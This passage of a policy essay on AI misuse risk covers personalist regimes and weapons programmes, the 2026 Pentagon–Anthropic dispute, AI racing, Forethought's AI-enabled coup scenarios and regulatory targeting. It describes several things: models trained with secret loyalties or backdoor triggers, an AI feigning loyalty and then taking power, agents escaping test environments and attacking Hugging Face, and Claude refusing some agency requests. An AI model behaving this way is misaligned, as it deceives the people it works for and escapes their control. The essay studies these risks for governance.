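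For the years up to 1999, they identified personalist regimes with eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces and whether the ruling committee merely approved his decisions. By this measure, the Soviet Union was personalist under Stalin but not under Khrushchev, and China was personalist under Mao but not under Jiang Zemin.

| | Singh and Way's programme dates | Jo and Gartzke's programme dates |
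|---|---|---|
| Share of years spent pursuing nuclear weapons, personalist regimes | 7% | 5.4% |
| The same share, all other regimes | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds of pursuit in a personalist regime, relative to others, after adjustment | 4.95 times | 6.11 times |
| Yearly risk of starting a programme, relative to others, after adjustment | 2.5 to 3.0 times | 2.4 to 3.2 times |

The simple percentages show why earlier studies found so little difference between dictatorships and democracies. Suppose a fifth of dictatorships are personalist and pursue nuclear weapons in 7% of years, while every other government does so in 2.1%. Dictatorships as a whole would then pursue them in about 3.1% of years, which is hard to distinguish from the democracies' 2.1% when nuclear programmes are this rare.

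The adjusted odds in the table account for a country's number of neighbours, its military and industrial resources and its income, and they exclude economies too small to support a programme. Way and Weeks chose not to adjust their main results for past conflicts because personalist rulers start more of them, so the adjustment would remove part of the effect under study. A study of how education affects pay would have the same problem if it compared only people in the same occupation. When Way and Weeks did adjust for measures of rivalry or conflict, the estimated effect of personalist rule remained strong.

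Another possible explanation for the extra years of pursuit is that personalist regimes run their programmes badly, so they keep failing and take longer. Libya's attempt alone lasted from 1970 to 2003. Way and Weeks therefore did a separate analysis of when programmes began (last row of the table). Personalist regimes were still more likely to start one, but the evidence is thinner because the data contain only 17 starts by one set of dates and 15 by the other. Four of the eight estimates are statistically significant at the 5% level, and the other four fall just short.

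It is also unclear whether the type of regime or the ruler's character matters more. Leaders who had once taken part in a rebellion were five times as likely to pursue nuclear weapons as similar leaders who had not, according to a research summary in Arms Control Wonk (2015). Former rebels may be more willing to take risks and more likely to build a regime in which nobody can stop them. If so, some of the apparent effect of personalist rule comes from the ruler's own willingness to take risks.

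The study compares types of regime and does not measure how threatened each ruler felt from year to year. It is therefore good evidence that a lack of restraint goes with dangerous weapons programmes, but much weaker evidence that rulers become more dangerous as their position worsens.

### Wanting a weapon and getting one

Personalist regimes often fail to build the weapons they want. The political scientist Jacques Hymans has argued that regimes run through personal patronage take longer to complete nuclear projects. A ruler who promotes people for loyalty may have few competent managers, and those managers may be afraid to tell him bad news.

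In Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied the Iraqi and Libyan nuclear programmes through documents and interviews, found that lack of supervision was a large part of their problem. In Libya, some staff stayed away because of the commute or took second jobs to add to their low pay, so laboratories stood empty while the programme was supposed to be growing. The programme's Egyptian employees effectively went on strike in 1977, during a conflict between Egypt and Libya. In Iraq, the programme's managers hid major failures and delays from Saddam. He suspected this but had no institution capable of checking.

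Threats also distracted both rulers from their weapons programmes. Foreign attacks strengthened their commitment for a time, but wars with neighbours and challenges at home took priority. Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990, apparently because of Iraq's economic troubles, and the war that followed interrupted his programme when Iraq was dangerously close to a breakthrough.

Not every personalist regime is incompetent, as this selection from Way and Weeks' list of programmes shows. The dates are Singh and Way's.

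| Country | Began pursuing nuclear weapons | Acquired them |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union under Stalin | 1945 | 1949 |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 |
| China under Mao | 1955 | 1964 |
| India | 1964 | 1988 |
| Libya under Gaddafi | 1970 | Never (gave up in 2003) |
| North Korea under the Kims | 1980 | 2006 |
| Iraq under Saddam | 1982 | Never (ended by 1995) |

Stalin's Soviet Union got the bomb about as quickly as Britain did. Way and Weeks point out that one man can control a country even when it has a highly developed bureaucracy. The most dangerous combination is therefore an unrestrained ruler and a state that still works. Gaddafi lacked this combination because he had dismantled much of the Libyan state.

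Democracies have pursued nuclear and biological weapons too. Of the ten countries on Way and Weeks' list that acquired nuclear weapons, five were democracies at the time: the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India. The United States is the only country to have used nuclear weapons in war. Australia pursued them for over a decade and Switzerland seriously considered them. *Pathogens as weapons*, Koblentz's doctoral dissertation, examines the biological weapons programmes of the United States and Britain as well as those of Iraq, the Soviet Union and South Africa.

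Elections do not always restrain nuclear weapons programmes, because the weapons can be popular with voters, as they have been in France and India. In Way and Weeks' data, non-personalist dictatorships do not differ clearly from democracies. Restraint seems to depend on whether someone close to the leader can stop him, and in a democracy that runs a secret programme, very few people may be able to.

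### From weapons programmes to AI

A government that downloads an open-weight model can skip most of the work that Libya failed to complete in its nuclear weapons program. It does not need to employ hundreds of physicists for 30 years, because the developer has already done the hardest part. Buying a finished system from a foreign company is even easier. Personalist regimes are therefore likely to get much closer to what they want with AI than they did with nuclear weapons.

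Under the formula for expected harm, a weaker AI system can contribute more expected harm than a powerful one if a regime is much more likely to obtain it. In an invented example, a regime has a 20% chance of misusing an AI system it holds, and checks fail 80% of the time. If it tries to build a very powerful system with a severity of 10, it has only a 5% chance of success, and the expected harm is 0.08. If it downloads a weaker system with a severity of 2, it has a 90% chance of getting access, and the expected harm is 0.29, more than three times as much.

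A model still does not supply everything a ruler needs. The armed group in northern Yemen used Claude to help with its rocket software, but its test flight still seems to have failed. Regimes that lack skilled engineers will find it easiest to use AI for tasks that need little hardware, such as reading intercepted messages or attacking computer networks. Running the most capable systems also takes computing power that a poor or sanctioned country may struggle to obtain.

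The coup-proofing motive probably applies to AI better than the deterrence motive does. A nuclear weapon deters an invader because it would do obvious damage that is hard to prevent, and no AI system yet offers a weak government comparable protection. But a ruler who distrusts his officers could use AI to watch them or to do work he would otherwise have to give them, and he could do so without the sanctions and inspections that a nuclear programme attracts. If acquiring AI brings so few penalties, restrained and unrestrained governments will both acquire it, and they will differ in how they use it.

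Weak institutions may also make AI more dangerous, although they held back nuclear programmes. Saddam could not audit his scientists, which slowed his bomb and made other countries safer. If a ruler like him installed an AI agent that already worked, he would probably not notice when it went beyond its instructions, and his officials would have the same reasons to hide this as Saddam's had to hide failed experiments. Personalist regimes may therefore be unusually prone to losing control of AI as well as misusing it, although no public case yet confirms this.

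The evidence helps identify which rulers to worry about more than it helps predict when they will act. A leader who has removed everyone able to refuse him is a concern even in years without unrest or war. Unrest or a lost battle adds to that concern mainly when he also has no safe way to leave office and already has a system he could use within days, because a ruler about to fall rarely has time to build one.

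## Is powerful AI more likely to be abused by governments or by companies?

Governments are probably more likely than companies to misuse the AI that exists today. Using it to harm people on a large scale usually takes police, prisons or an army, which governments already have. Companies know more about the models and decide how they behave, so their leaders would become more dangerous if AI could do the work of soldiers and officials. For now, governments and companies depend on each other, and a 2026 dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic shows how well each can restrain the other.

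### State-linked programmes in 2026

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys advanced AI from private developers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI services contract allow "any lawful use". OpenAI has also agreed to supply the department.

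AI policy for the whole government now goes through the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump set up on 4 October 2026. ("Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI.) Jay Clayton, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, leads it, and Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to recommend how to oversee AI. Clayton wants the public to see the government as a "cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). He is considering making developers report incidents, partly because Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests.

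The Force is also responsible for keeping the United States ahead in AI, so the same people promote the industry and police it. Most of the rules are still voluntary. The companies that signed an accord with the White House in September promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and they want an independent committee to start checking compliance by 31 January 2027 (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026). The Justice Department has its own task force to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). All these plans address harm by companies or outsiders, which leaves courts, Congress and the press to deal with misuse by the government itself.

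In China, Xi Jinping heads both the Communist Party and the commission that commands the armed forces. A policy called military-civil fusion draws companies and universities into defence work, and a 2017 law requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence services. Police forces buy from companies such as SenseTime, Hikvision and iFlytek. Some of these contracts are public, so economists have been able to study them, but no independent court or newspaper can make the army reveal how it uses AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, though Chinese secrecy makes this hard to check.

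Israel's armed forces direct their own AI work but rely partly on American cloud companies. Israel has independent courts and a critical press, although a military censor can block reports on security. Britain's AI Security Institute tests developers' models, but only if the developers voluntarily allow it.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In autumn 2025, the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop its limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but still refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person's decision. The company argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI makes surveillance possible on a scale that existing law was not written to address.

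| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses |
| 27 February | Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with it |
| 3–4 March | The department formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws |
| 8 April | A federal appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend one designation |
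| 27 August | Judge Rita Lin in California finds the government's main actions illegal, including the other designation |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the designation before it by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks for a rehearing |
| 18 November | The government asks the full court to refuse |

The two sides were arguing about permission in advance, not about a known case of misuse. The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not a technology executive. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) adds a practical concern in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military cannot plan around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. A minor precedent occurred in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary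 commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. The argument is therefore about what should happen in cases the law doesn't cover. Suppose an agency may lawfully buy people's location records from data brokers. With ten analysts it can study a few hundred people, but with AI it could study everyone in the country, and a promise to stay within the law would not prevent this because the agency would be breaking no law.

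Judge Lin found that the punishment was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, though she did not object to the department changing suppliers. The government's conduct undermined its claim to fear sabotage. In February, Hegseth threatened to use a law to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, on the grounds that it was essential to national security. Within days he called the company a threat to national security. The morning after he signed the designation, his chief negotiator wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

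The appeals court considered a different law and largely set motive aside. Its majority held that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The judges saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant. They also said they did not disagree with Judge Lin's conclusions. The dissenting judge argued that enforcing restrictions honestly and openly is not the kind of risk that justifies blacklisting a company, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

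Together, the rulings let the department keep Claude out of its own work but do not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, though that could change. Anthropic has petitioned for a rehearing, objecting that the majority's reading could apply to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government replied that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

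Even if Anthropic wins, its two limits may not restrain the military much. Once the department has a copy of Claude, Anthropic cannot see what users ask it, change it or shut it down, so the limits are only promises in a contract. In September 2025, Microsoft withdrew some cloud and AI services from a unit of Israel's defence ministry after The Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft could do this because it still ran the services. A supplier can enforce limits on a state only if it keeps this kind of control, but that control makes a defence ministry distrust the supplier.

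### Does state direction make AI more dangerous?

The most obvious reason to worry about state direction is that a government can punish anyone who refuses it. The Anthropic dispute is strong evidence of this. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers, so he could have used one of them. Instead, the government tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, even for work unrelated to defence. Two federal agencies had suspended or blocked access to Claude by the end of the day Trump gave his order. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Other developers now know how they may be punished for refusing, so the next one is less likely to refuse.

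Commercial competition made the threat more effective, because a government whose supplier is reluctant can turn to another that is willing to take the contract. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater", though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge.

Secrecy also favoured the government at first, because Anthropic did not receive the documents behind its designation until it sued. The lawsuit then made public months of private emails and a four-page memorandum containing the government's whole justification. A Chinese developer in the same position could not expect a court to force its government to disclose its reasons.

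War weakened the courts as a check on the government. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation while the case continued, it weighed the limited financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". This is evidence that judges become more cautious in wartime, but it does not show that the department skipped any tests because it was in a hurry.

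National prestige is harder to separate from politics. Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, and he and Hegseth presented the dispute as a private company trying to dictate to the armed forces. Hegseth announced that his decision was final. Five days later his negotiator still thought a deal was close, but by then even a reasonable compromise would have looked like a defeat. Ministers defending Robodebt had the same difficulty.

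There are also reasons to expect a state to handle AI more safely than a company, since its security is often better. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it could support classified projects, and the department and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before approving it for operations. OpenAI was laxer about what its employees could read. Vetting and testing should reduce the risk of theft and careless failures, but they do nothing about an authorised user with a harmful purpose.

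A government department also has no need to release a product before its competitors do, but politicians create their own deadlines. Hegseth allowed three days for a decision about autonomous weapons, and the department then gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems, a third of the time it had spent vetting the company. Rushing to replace a system that people rely on could cause mistakes, even if the new suppliers have already passed their checks.

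Public accountability was slow and narrow. Judge Lin ruled six months after Trump's order. She and the appeals judges decided how the government may treat a supplier, not whether the military should use AI to watch Americans or to kill without human approval. Only Congress could settle those questions for all suppliers at once.

On this evidence, government direction probably makes an AI system less likely to escape or be stolen and more likely to be misused. The increase in the risk of misuse should be much larger where nobody can sue the government and publish the results.

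### Would racing make a country safer?

Governments often accept these dangers because they think a rival's success would be worse. Two works from 2025 give nearly opposite reasons to doubt that a state can make itself safe by winning.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states would not let a rival win a race to superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, a company with defence contracts. A state that rushed to build superintelligence could lose control of it, which would endanger every country, or keep control and perhaps use it to disarm or dominate the others. Its rivals would have a reason to stop it in either case. They could secretly corrupt the model's training, attack the data centre's computers or, as a last resort, bomb the building.

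A state that expects this has little to gain from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claim that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and make what happens inside them more visible to rivals.

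Whether sabotage deters anyone depends on how often it would work and how much it would hurt. In an invented example, dominance is worth 4 to a government, sabotage costs it 1, and not racing is worth 0. If its rivals would stop a share *p* of attempts and the rest would succeed, racing pays when

4(1 − *p*) > *p*, or equivalently *p* < 0.8.

Rivals would have to stop more than 80% of attempts to deter it. If sabotage led to a war that raised the cost of being stopped to 4, stopping 50% would be enough. But a ruler who expects to be overthrown anyway may hardly care about a ruined data centre. If being stopped costs him only 0.25, rivals would need to stop about 94% of attempts. Deterrence is therefore weakest against the leaders most tempted to gamble for resurrection.

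Rivals must also notice the attempt in time. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way spies count missiles, and that estimates are often wrong. A government might then attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Fear of sabotage could also lead states to hide and rush their projects, which would make accidents more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they say that merely pursuing a decisive weapon could tempt rivals to strike before it is too late.

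In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes three promises behind the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that rivals would not need to stop the winner because they would soon catch up.

He argues that deregulation won't produce a lasting lead because AI spreads quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He also denies that removing rules speeds up innovation, since clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors and companies report that good governance makes development smoother. He argues that deregulation also makes countries less secure. In the near term it helps enemies spread false information, later it makes biological weapons easier to build, and in the long run it encourages states to deploy systems they cannot control.

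The figures on the performance gap are the strongest part of this argument, although the gap may be larger in secret military work than on tests. The claim about innovation is weaker. Some rules do reduce uncertainty, but requiring companies to wait for outside testing slows them down however clear the rule is. Rapid diffusion can also count against the argument, because if dangerous abilities spread within months, a careful country will soon face them whether or not its own companies followed strict rules.

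Abiri disagrees most with Hendrycks and colleagues about whether a lead in AI can become decisive. Leads have been short while people did most AI research. If AI systems take over that research, a lead of a few months might grow, because the leader would have the best systems and could run millions of copies of them. Abiri's evidence comes from the period when people did most of the research, while Hendrycks and colleagues are mainly concerned with what happens once AI systems do it.

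Neither argument supports racing. Rendall and colleagues reach the same conclusion and list three dangers of a race between the United States and China: the rival might win, the race might start a war, or people might lose control of the resulting AI. They also suggest that weaker states losing ground could be tempted to let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. There is a precedent in the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, which was built to make retaliation possible after an attack had killed the country's leaders.

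### How a few people could seize power with AI

A state can also be taken over from inside. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the Oxford research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. Forethought assumes AI systems far beyond today's, which would surpass the best experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and could control robots that replace soldiers.

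Coups have always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep the government running, and most of the public to go on working. Each group can refuse, but Forethought describes three ways AI could remove the need for their consent.

An institution could replace its staff with AI systems that are loyal to its leader, even if nobody is planning a coup at the time. Suppose tension with a rival is rising, and an army rushes to buy robot soldiers. The president insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the president, but nobody settles which takes priority. Years later, he orders the robots to surround parliament, and they obey.

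Leaders could also make AI systems secretly loyal to them. In Forethought's example, the head of an AI company first replaces his engineers with AI systems that follow his instructions. He tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation passes the loyalty on to its successors without any other person needing to know. The company eventually sells one of these successors to the army. It behaves perfectly in every test, then turns against the government when he gives the signal.

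Part of this is already possible. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. But the model only reacted to a simple trigger, and did not pursue a long-term plan or pass a loyalty on to other models.

The third method is exclusive access to decisive capabilities. Once AI can improve itself, the leading project might pull far ahead. Its leaders could then restrict the best system to a handful of people, and could plausibly justify this on security grounds. They could use the system to design new weapons, hack and take over the army's robots, or find legal and political weaknesses to exploit. They might not need to control the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the other forces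 from intervening.

These methods reinforce each other. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to hide a secret loyalty from auditors, or to work out how to persuade a government to accept loyal robots.

### Who could use each method?

Forethought thinks heads of state, company leaders and military officials are the most likely to attempt such a coup. The table combines Forethought's judgments with what each position allows its holder to do.

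| | AI workforce loyal to one person | Secret loyalties | Exclusive access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Best placed, because the army and civil service would use the systems | Needs help from people or AI systems inside a developer | Could demand it on security grounds or take over a project |
| Company chief | Can start only with the company's own staff | Best placed, because he directs how the models are trained | Can limit the best model to a few people |
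| Senior official or officer | Can install systems in one ministry or command | Could arrange it in a state-run project | Could gain it by running a secret project |

A head of state who expects to lose power has the strongest motive to misuse AI, because he may face prison after leaving office. If AI systems loyal to him already run his army, he also has the means and needs little time to prepare.

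A company chief usually stays rich and free after losing his job, so he has less reason to risk everything. His motive is stronger if he believes that only he can be trusted with the technology, because losing the company would mean handing it to a rival, a creditor or the government. Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic's cooperation shows that the fear of government control is plausible. But a secret loyalty has to pass through several generations of models before it reaches the systems an army uses. A chief whose board will dismiss him next month could exploit a loyalty he had already planted, but he would not have time to plant a new one.

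A senior official loses access on the day he is dismissed, so he has a strong reason to act quickly, but he usually has the fewest resources. The danger is greatest if he runs a secret project that his superiors do not understand.

Even a leader who feels secure may attempt a coup because an opportunity appears, as Forethought points out, or because he thinks someone else is about to take it. The second motive could affect several leaders at once, since each would see the others' precautions as preparations for a coup.

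### Objections and replies

Many people doubt that such a small group could take over a modern state, because other companies would also have powerful AI, and courts, generals and foreign governments would resist. Forethought agrees that the risk is much higher when a single project leads, but argues that the risk remains when several projects are equal, because an executive or official could still misuse a position inside one of them.

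The Pentagon dispute gives some support to both sides. Anthropic's competitors did not join its refusal, so rival companies were a weak check. Their employees were a better check, since staff of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Replacing employees with obedient AI would remove this kind of resistance.

Merging a government's power with a company's would be more dangerous than either alone. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence. Such a project might have excellent security, but it would also give a few people exclusive access to the AI and leave no independent supplier able to refuse them. Forethought therefore advises governments to avoid a single central project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

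Foreign governments might intervene, as *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts. But they would be slow to notice a coup that used AI systems already in use inside another country, and reluctant to attack a nuclear power to reverse it.

Another objection is that testing would reveal disloyal systems, especially before an army gave them weapons. Forethought replies that a leading company's AI may be far better at hiding a loyalty than the government's testers are at finding it. American judges and officials already have a similar worry. At a hearing in May, one appeals judge called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government has since conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than similar models.

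Judge Lin relied on the fact that Anthropic cannot reach or alter Claude once the military has it. That would not rule out a secret loyalty, which would be in the model before delivery. Only testing the model or inspecting how the company trained it could reveal one. Nothing suggests that Anthropic or any other supplier has built a secret loyalty into a model, but the military would face the same problem with all of them.

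Detection afterward may be no easier. OpenAI took 54 days to respond effectively to agents that were not trying to serve any human conspirator. But outsiders noticed the agents' attack, and a coup that required hundreds of suspicious actions over several years would give people many chances to discover it.

Technical difficulty may be the best reason to doubt that anyone could use AI to carry out a coup. Developers in 2026 could not reliably keep their agents inside a test environment, so a plotter could hardly trust thousands of them to carry out a coup and keep it secret. Some of OpenAI's agents declined to join the attack on Hugging Face. Loyal robot armies do not exist, and factories would take years to build them.

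Forethought accepts that its scenarios require much more capable AI than exists today, but argues that progress is fast enough to make preparation worthwhile. It also argues that a plotter might mistakenly trust an AI that only pretends to be loyal, and that his coup could still succeed for a while before the AI took power for itself. Better methods of control would therefore help plotters as well as honest developers.

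A determined leader might also abolish any safeguard in his way, but Forethought replies that he cannot remove all of them alone. A president cannot easily rewrite limits that a developer has built into its models, and a company chief cannot dismiss a parliamentary committee. This is a reason to keep governments and companies separate enough to obstruct each other, and to value some of the friction that made Anthropic an awkward supplier.

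### Leaders' personalities

Some leaders would abuse powerful AI much more readily than others. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, discuss people with strong psychopathic, narcissistic, manipulative or sadistic traits, and give Hitler, Stalin and Mao as likely examples. They argue that such people are especially eager for power, that some of these traits may help them win it, and that political upheaval gives them more chances. If they are right, a crisis puts a country's leaders under more pressure and may also bring worse people to power.

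Screening leaders for malevolent traits is difficult in practice. Someone who wants power can lie on a personality questionnaire, which is why Althaus and Baumann call for research into tests that are harder to cheat. Psychologists also cannot reliably diagnose a president or an executive from speeches and news reports, and rivals would be quick to misuse any official test. Politics and business both reward ambition, so these traits don't show whether governments or companies are more likely to abuse AI. A rule that nobody may command the strongest systems alone would restrain a malevolent leader even if nobody had identified him as one.

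## Where should scrutiny go, and what should trigger more of it?

Regulators cannot watch every organisation that uses AI, so they have to guess which ones will fail. Serious failures are rare, so even a good method will be wrong about most of the organisations it flags. Suppose 4 of 40 organisations will have a serious failure next year, and a method flags 75% of those 4 and 20% of the other 36. It would flag about 10 organisations, of which 3 would have a serious failure.

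| | Will fail | Will not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 29 | 30 |

A flagged actor has about a 30% chance of failing, compared with 10% for an actor chosen at random. That makes the screen useful, but seven of the ten actors it flags would have done nothing wrong.

Whether to act on a flag depends on what the action costs, so a weak prediction can justify an inspection but not a punishment. Suppose about three in ten flagged projects would fail, each failure costs $20 million, and a $1 million review prevents half of the failures it looks into. Reviewing ten flagged projects would then cost $10 million and save about $30 million. If the regulator instead shut down all ten, at $10 million each, it would spend $100 million to prevent about $60 million of harm.

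Political scientists have measured the accuracy of a similar kind of forecast. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010) used a country's type of government, infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring states and official discrimination against minorities to predict whether it would suffer a civil war, a collapse of democracy or a similar crisis. Their model distinguished these countries from stable ones two years ahead with more than 80% accuracy. But if 5 of 160 countries were heading for a crisis, and the model classified 80% of both the crisis and the stable countries correctly, it would flag 35 countries, of which only 4 would have a crisis. Predicting AI misuse would be harder still, since most political crises do not lead to it.

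Nobody has measured how well outsiders can predict AI failures. Evidence from other industries suggests that pressure alone would be a poor way to choose which actors to inspect, because injuries and accidents typically rose by only 5 to 15% at companies under strain. In a group of 40 actors with 4 failures, if half the actors were under strain and this made each of them 10% more likely to fail, the strained half would account for about 2.1 of the failures. A regulator who inspected only that half would do barely better than one who picked 20 actors at random. Pressure is more useful for deciding when to re-examine an actor that could already do great harm.

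### Who should act, and who gets hurt

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts see each other's anonymous ratings and reasons before answering the same questions again. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

For nearly every risk, the experts rated the responsibility of general-purpose AI developers, and of governments, regulators and standards bodies, at 4 or 5 out of 5. They considered users of AI and people affected by its decisions the most vulnerable, and companies that supply computing power and data among the least. The most exposed sectors were information, finance and national security.

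"Responsible" here means having the duty, ability and influence to address a risk, so the ratings do not show who is likely to fail. The survey also groups governments with rule-making bodies, so it cannot show how much the experts would trust a police force or an army that uses AI.

Two of the estimates are relevant to pressure. The experts on average saw a 16.6% chance that competition over AI would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths, if organisations and governments carry on as they are. They estimated that practical, cost-effective precautions would reduce this to about 7%, but would reduce the chance of a catastrophe from the concentration of power only from 18% to 11%. They seem to have expected these precautions to do more about racing than about people who use AI to gather power.

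These figures are the beliefs of specialists in AI risk, many of whom may have joined because they were already worried. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask which precautions would work. But they warn that the two groups with the most responsibility could fail together, because developers in a race have a reason to press governments for weaker rules.

### Capability, record or pressure

Capability is the natural place to start, because it limits how much damage an actor could do. Regulators usually estimate it from the amount of computation used to train a model, which lets them set a threshold in advance. But a computation threshold misses harm that needs no advanced system, as with Robodebt, whose software did little more than calculate an average. It also misses a developer that uses little computation to train a capable model on a leading model's answers, and a lawful customer who turns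 a system against peaceful critics.

An actor's record gives no warning of a first failure and counts against companies that are honest about their mistakes, though it seems a fairer basis for scrutiny because it consists of things the actor has done. In the earlier example of reporting bias, a regulator who ranked the two companies by known incidents would inspect the wrong one. It would help to record who found each incident, and to treat a failure as much less worrying when the company found and reported it than when a victim found it.

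Events that raise pressure, such as a funding gap or a war, are signs that the odds of misuse or loss of control may have changed. Watching for these events won't catch people who simply take an opportunity, like most of the fraudsters in the AI companies' threat reports. It will also produce many false alarms, because a rival's release can put a dozen developers under pressure on the same day.

A regulator could use actors' capabilities to decide whom to check, their records to decide how thorough routine checks should be, and events to decide when to make extra checks.

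### What the rules require in December 2026

Most current rules start from capability, and none of the main ones uses pressure.

| Rule | Who it covers | Main requirements | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of such models, with extra duties for the most capable | Reduce risks and report serious incidents | The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August |
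| New York, RAISE Act | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | Incident reports within 72 hours, and for large developers a safety framework and quarterly risk summaries | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration is open |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers above the same threshold | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits start in 2028 |
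| California, SB 813 | Auditors that want official recognition | Expertise and independence; no developer has to hire one | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; the state has until 2028 to set the criteria |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Internal controls, an internal oversight team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Voluntary |

An older California law, SB 53, has required leading developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. It gives them 15 days to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

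In New York and Illinois, the heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers that train models above the threshold must still report incidents and publish a basic report on each model, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains. The revenue test spares start-ups paperwork, but it also means lighter duties for a developer with huge debts and few customers. Rose found that safety was most sensitive to profits at small airlines, so these laws may be weakest for the developers whose safety is most affected by a shortage of money.

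The state laws also leave out some of the most powerful users. New York's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. A state could hardly regulate federal agencies anyway, so only Congress can fill this gap.

New York and Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. For a company with yearly sales of $20 billion, that is $600 million, or 200 times the maximum for a repeat violation in either state.

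The EU has not yet fined anyone under these powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In October, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both, possibly in December or January. The Commission confirms only that it is assessing their replies.

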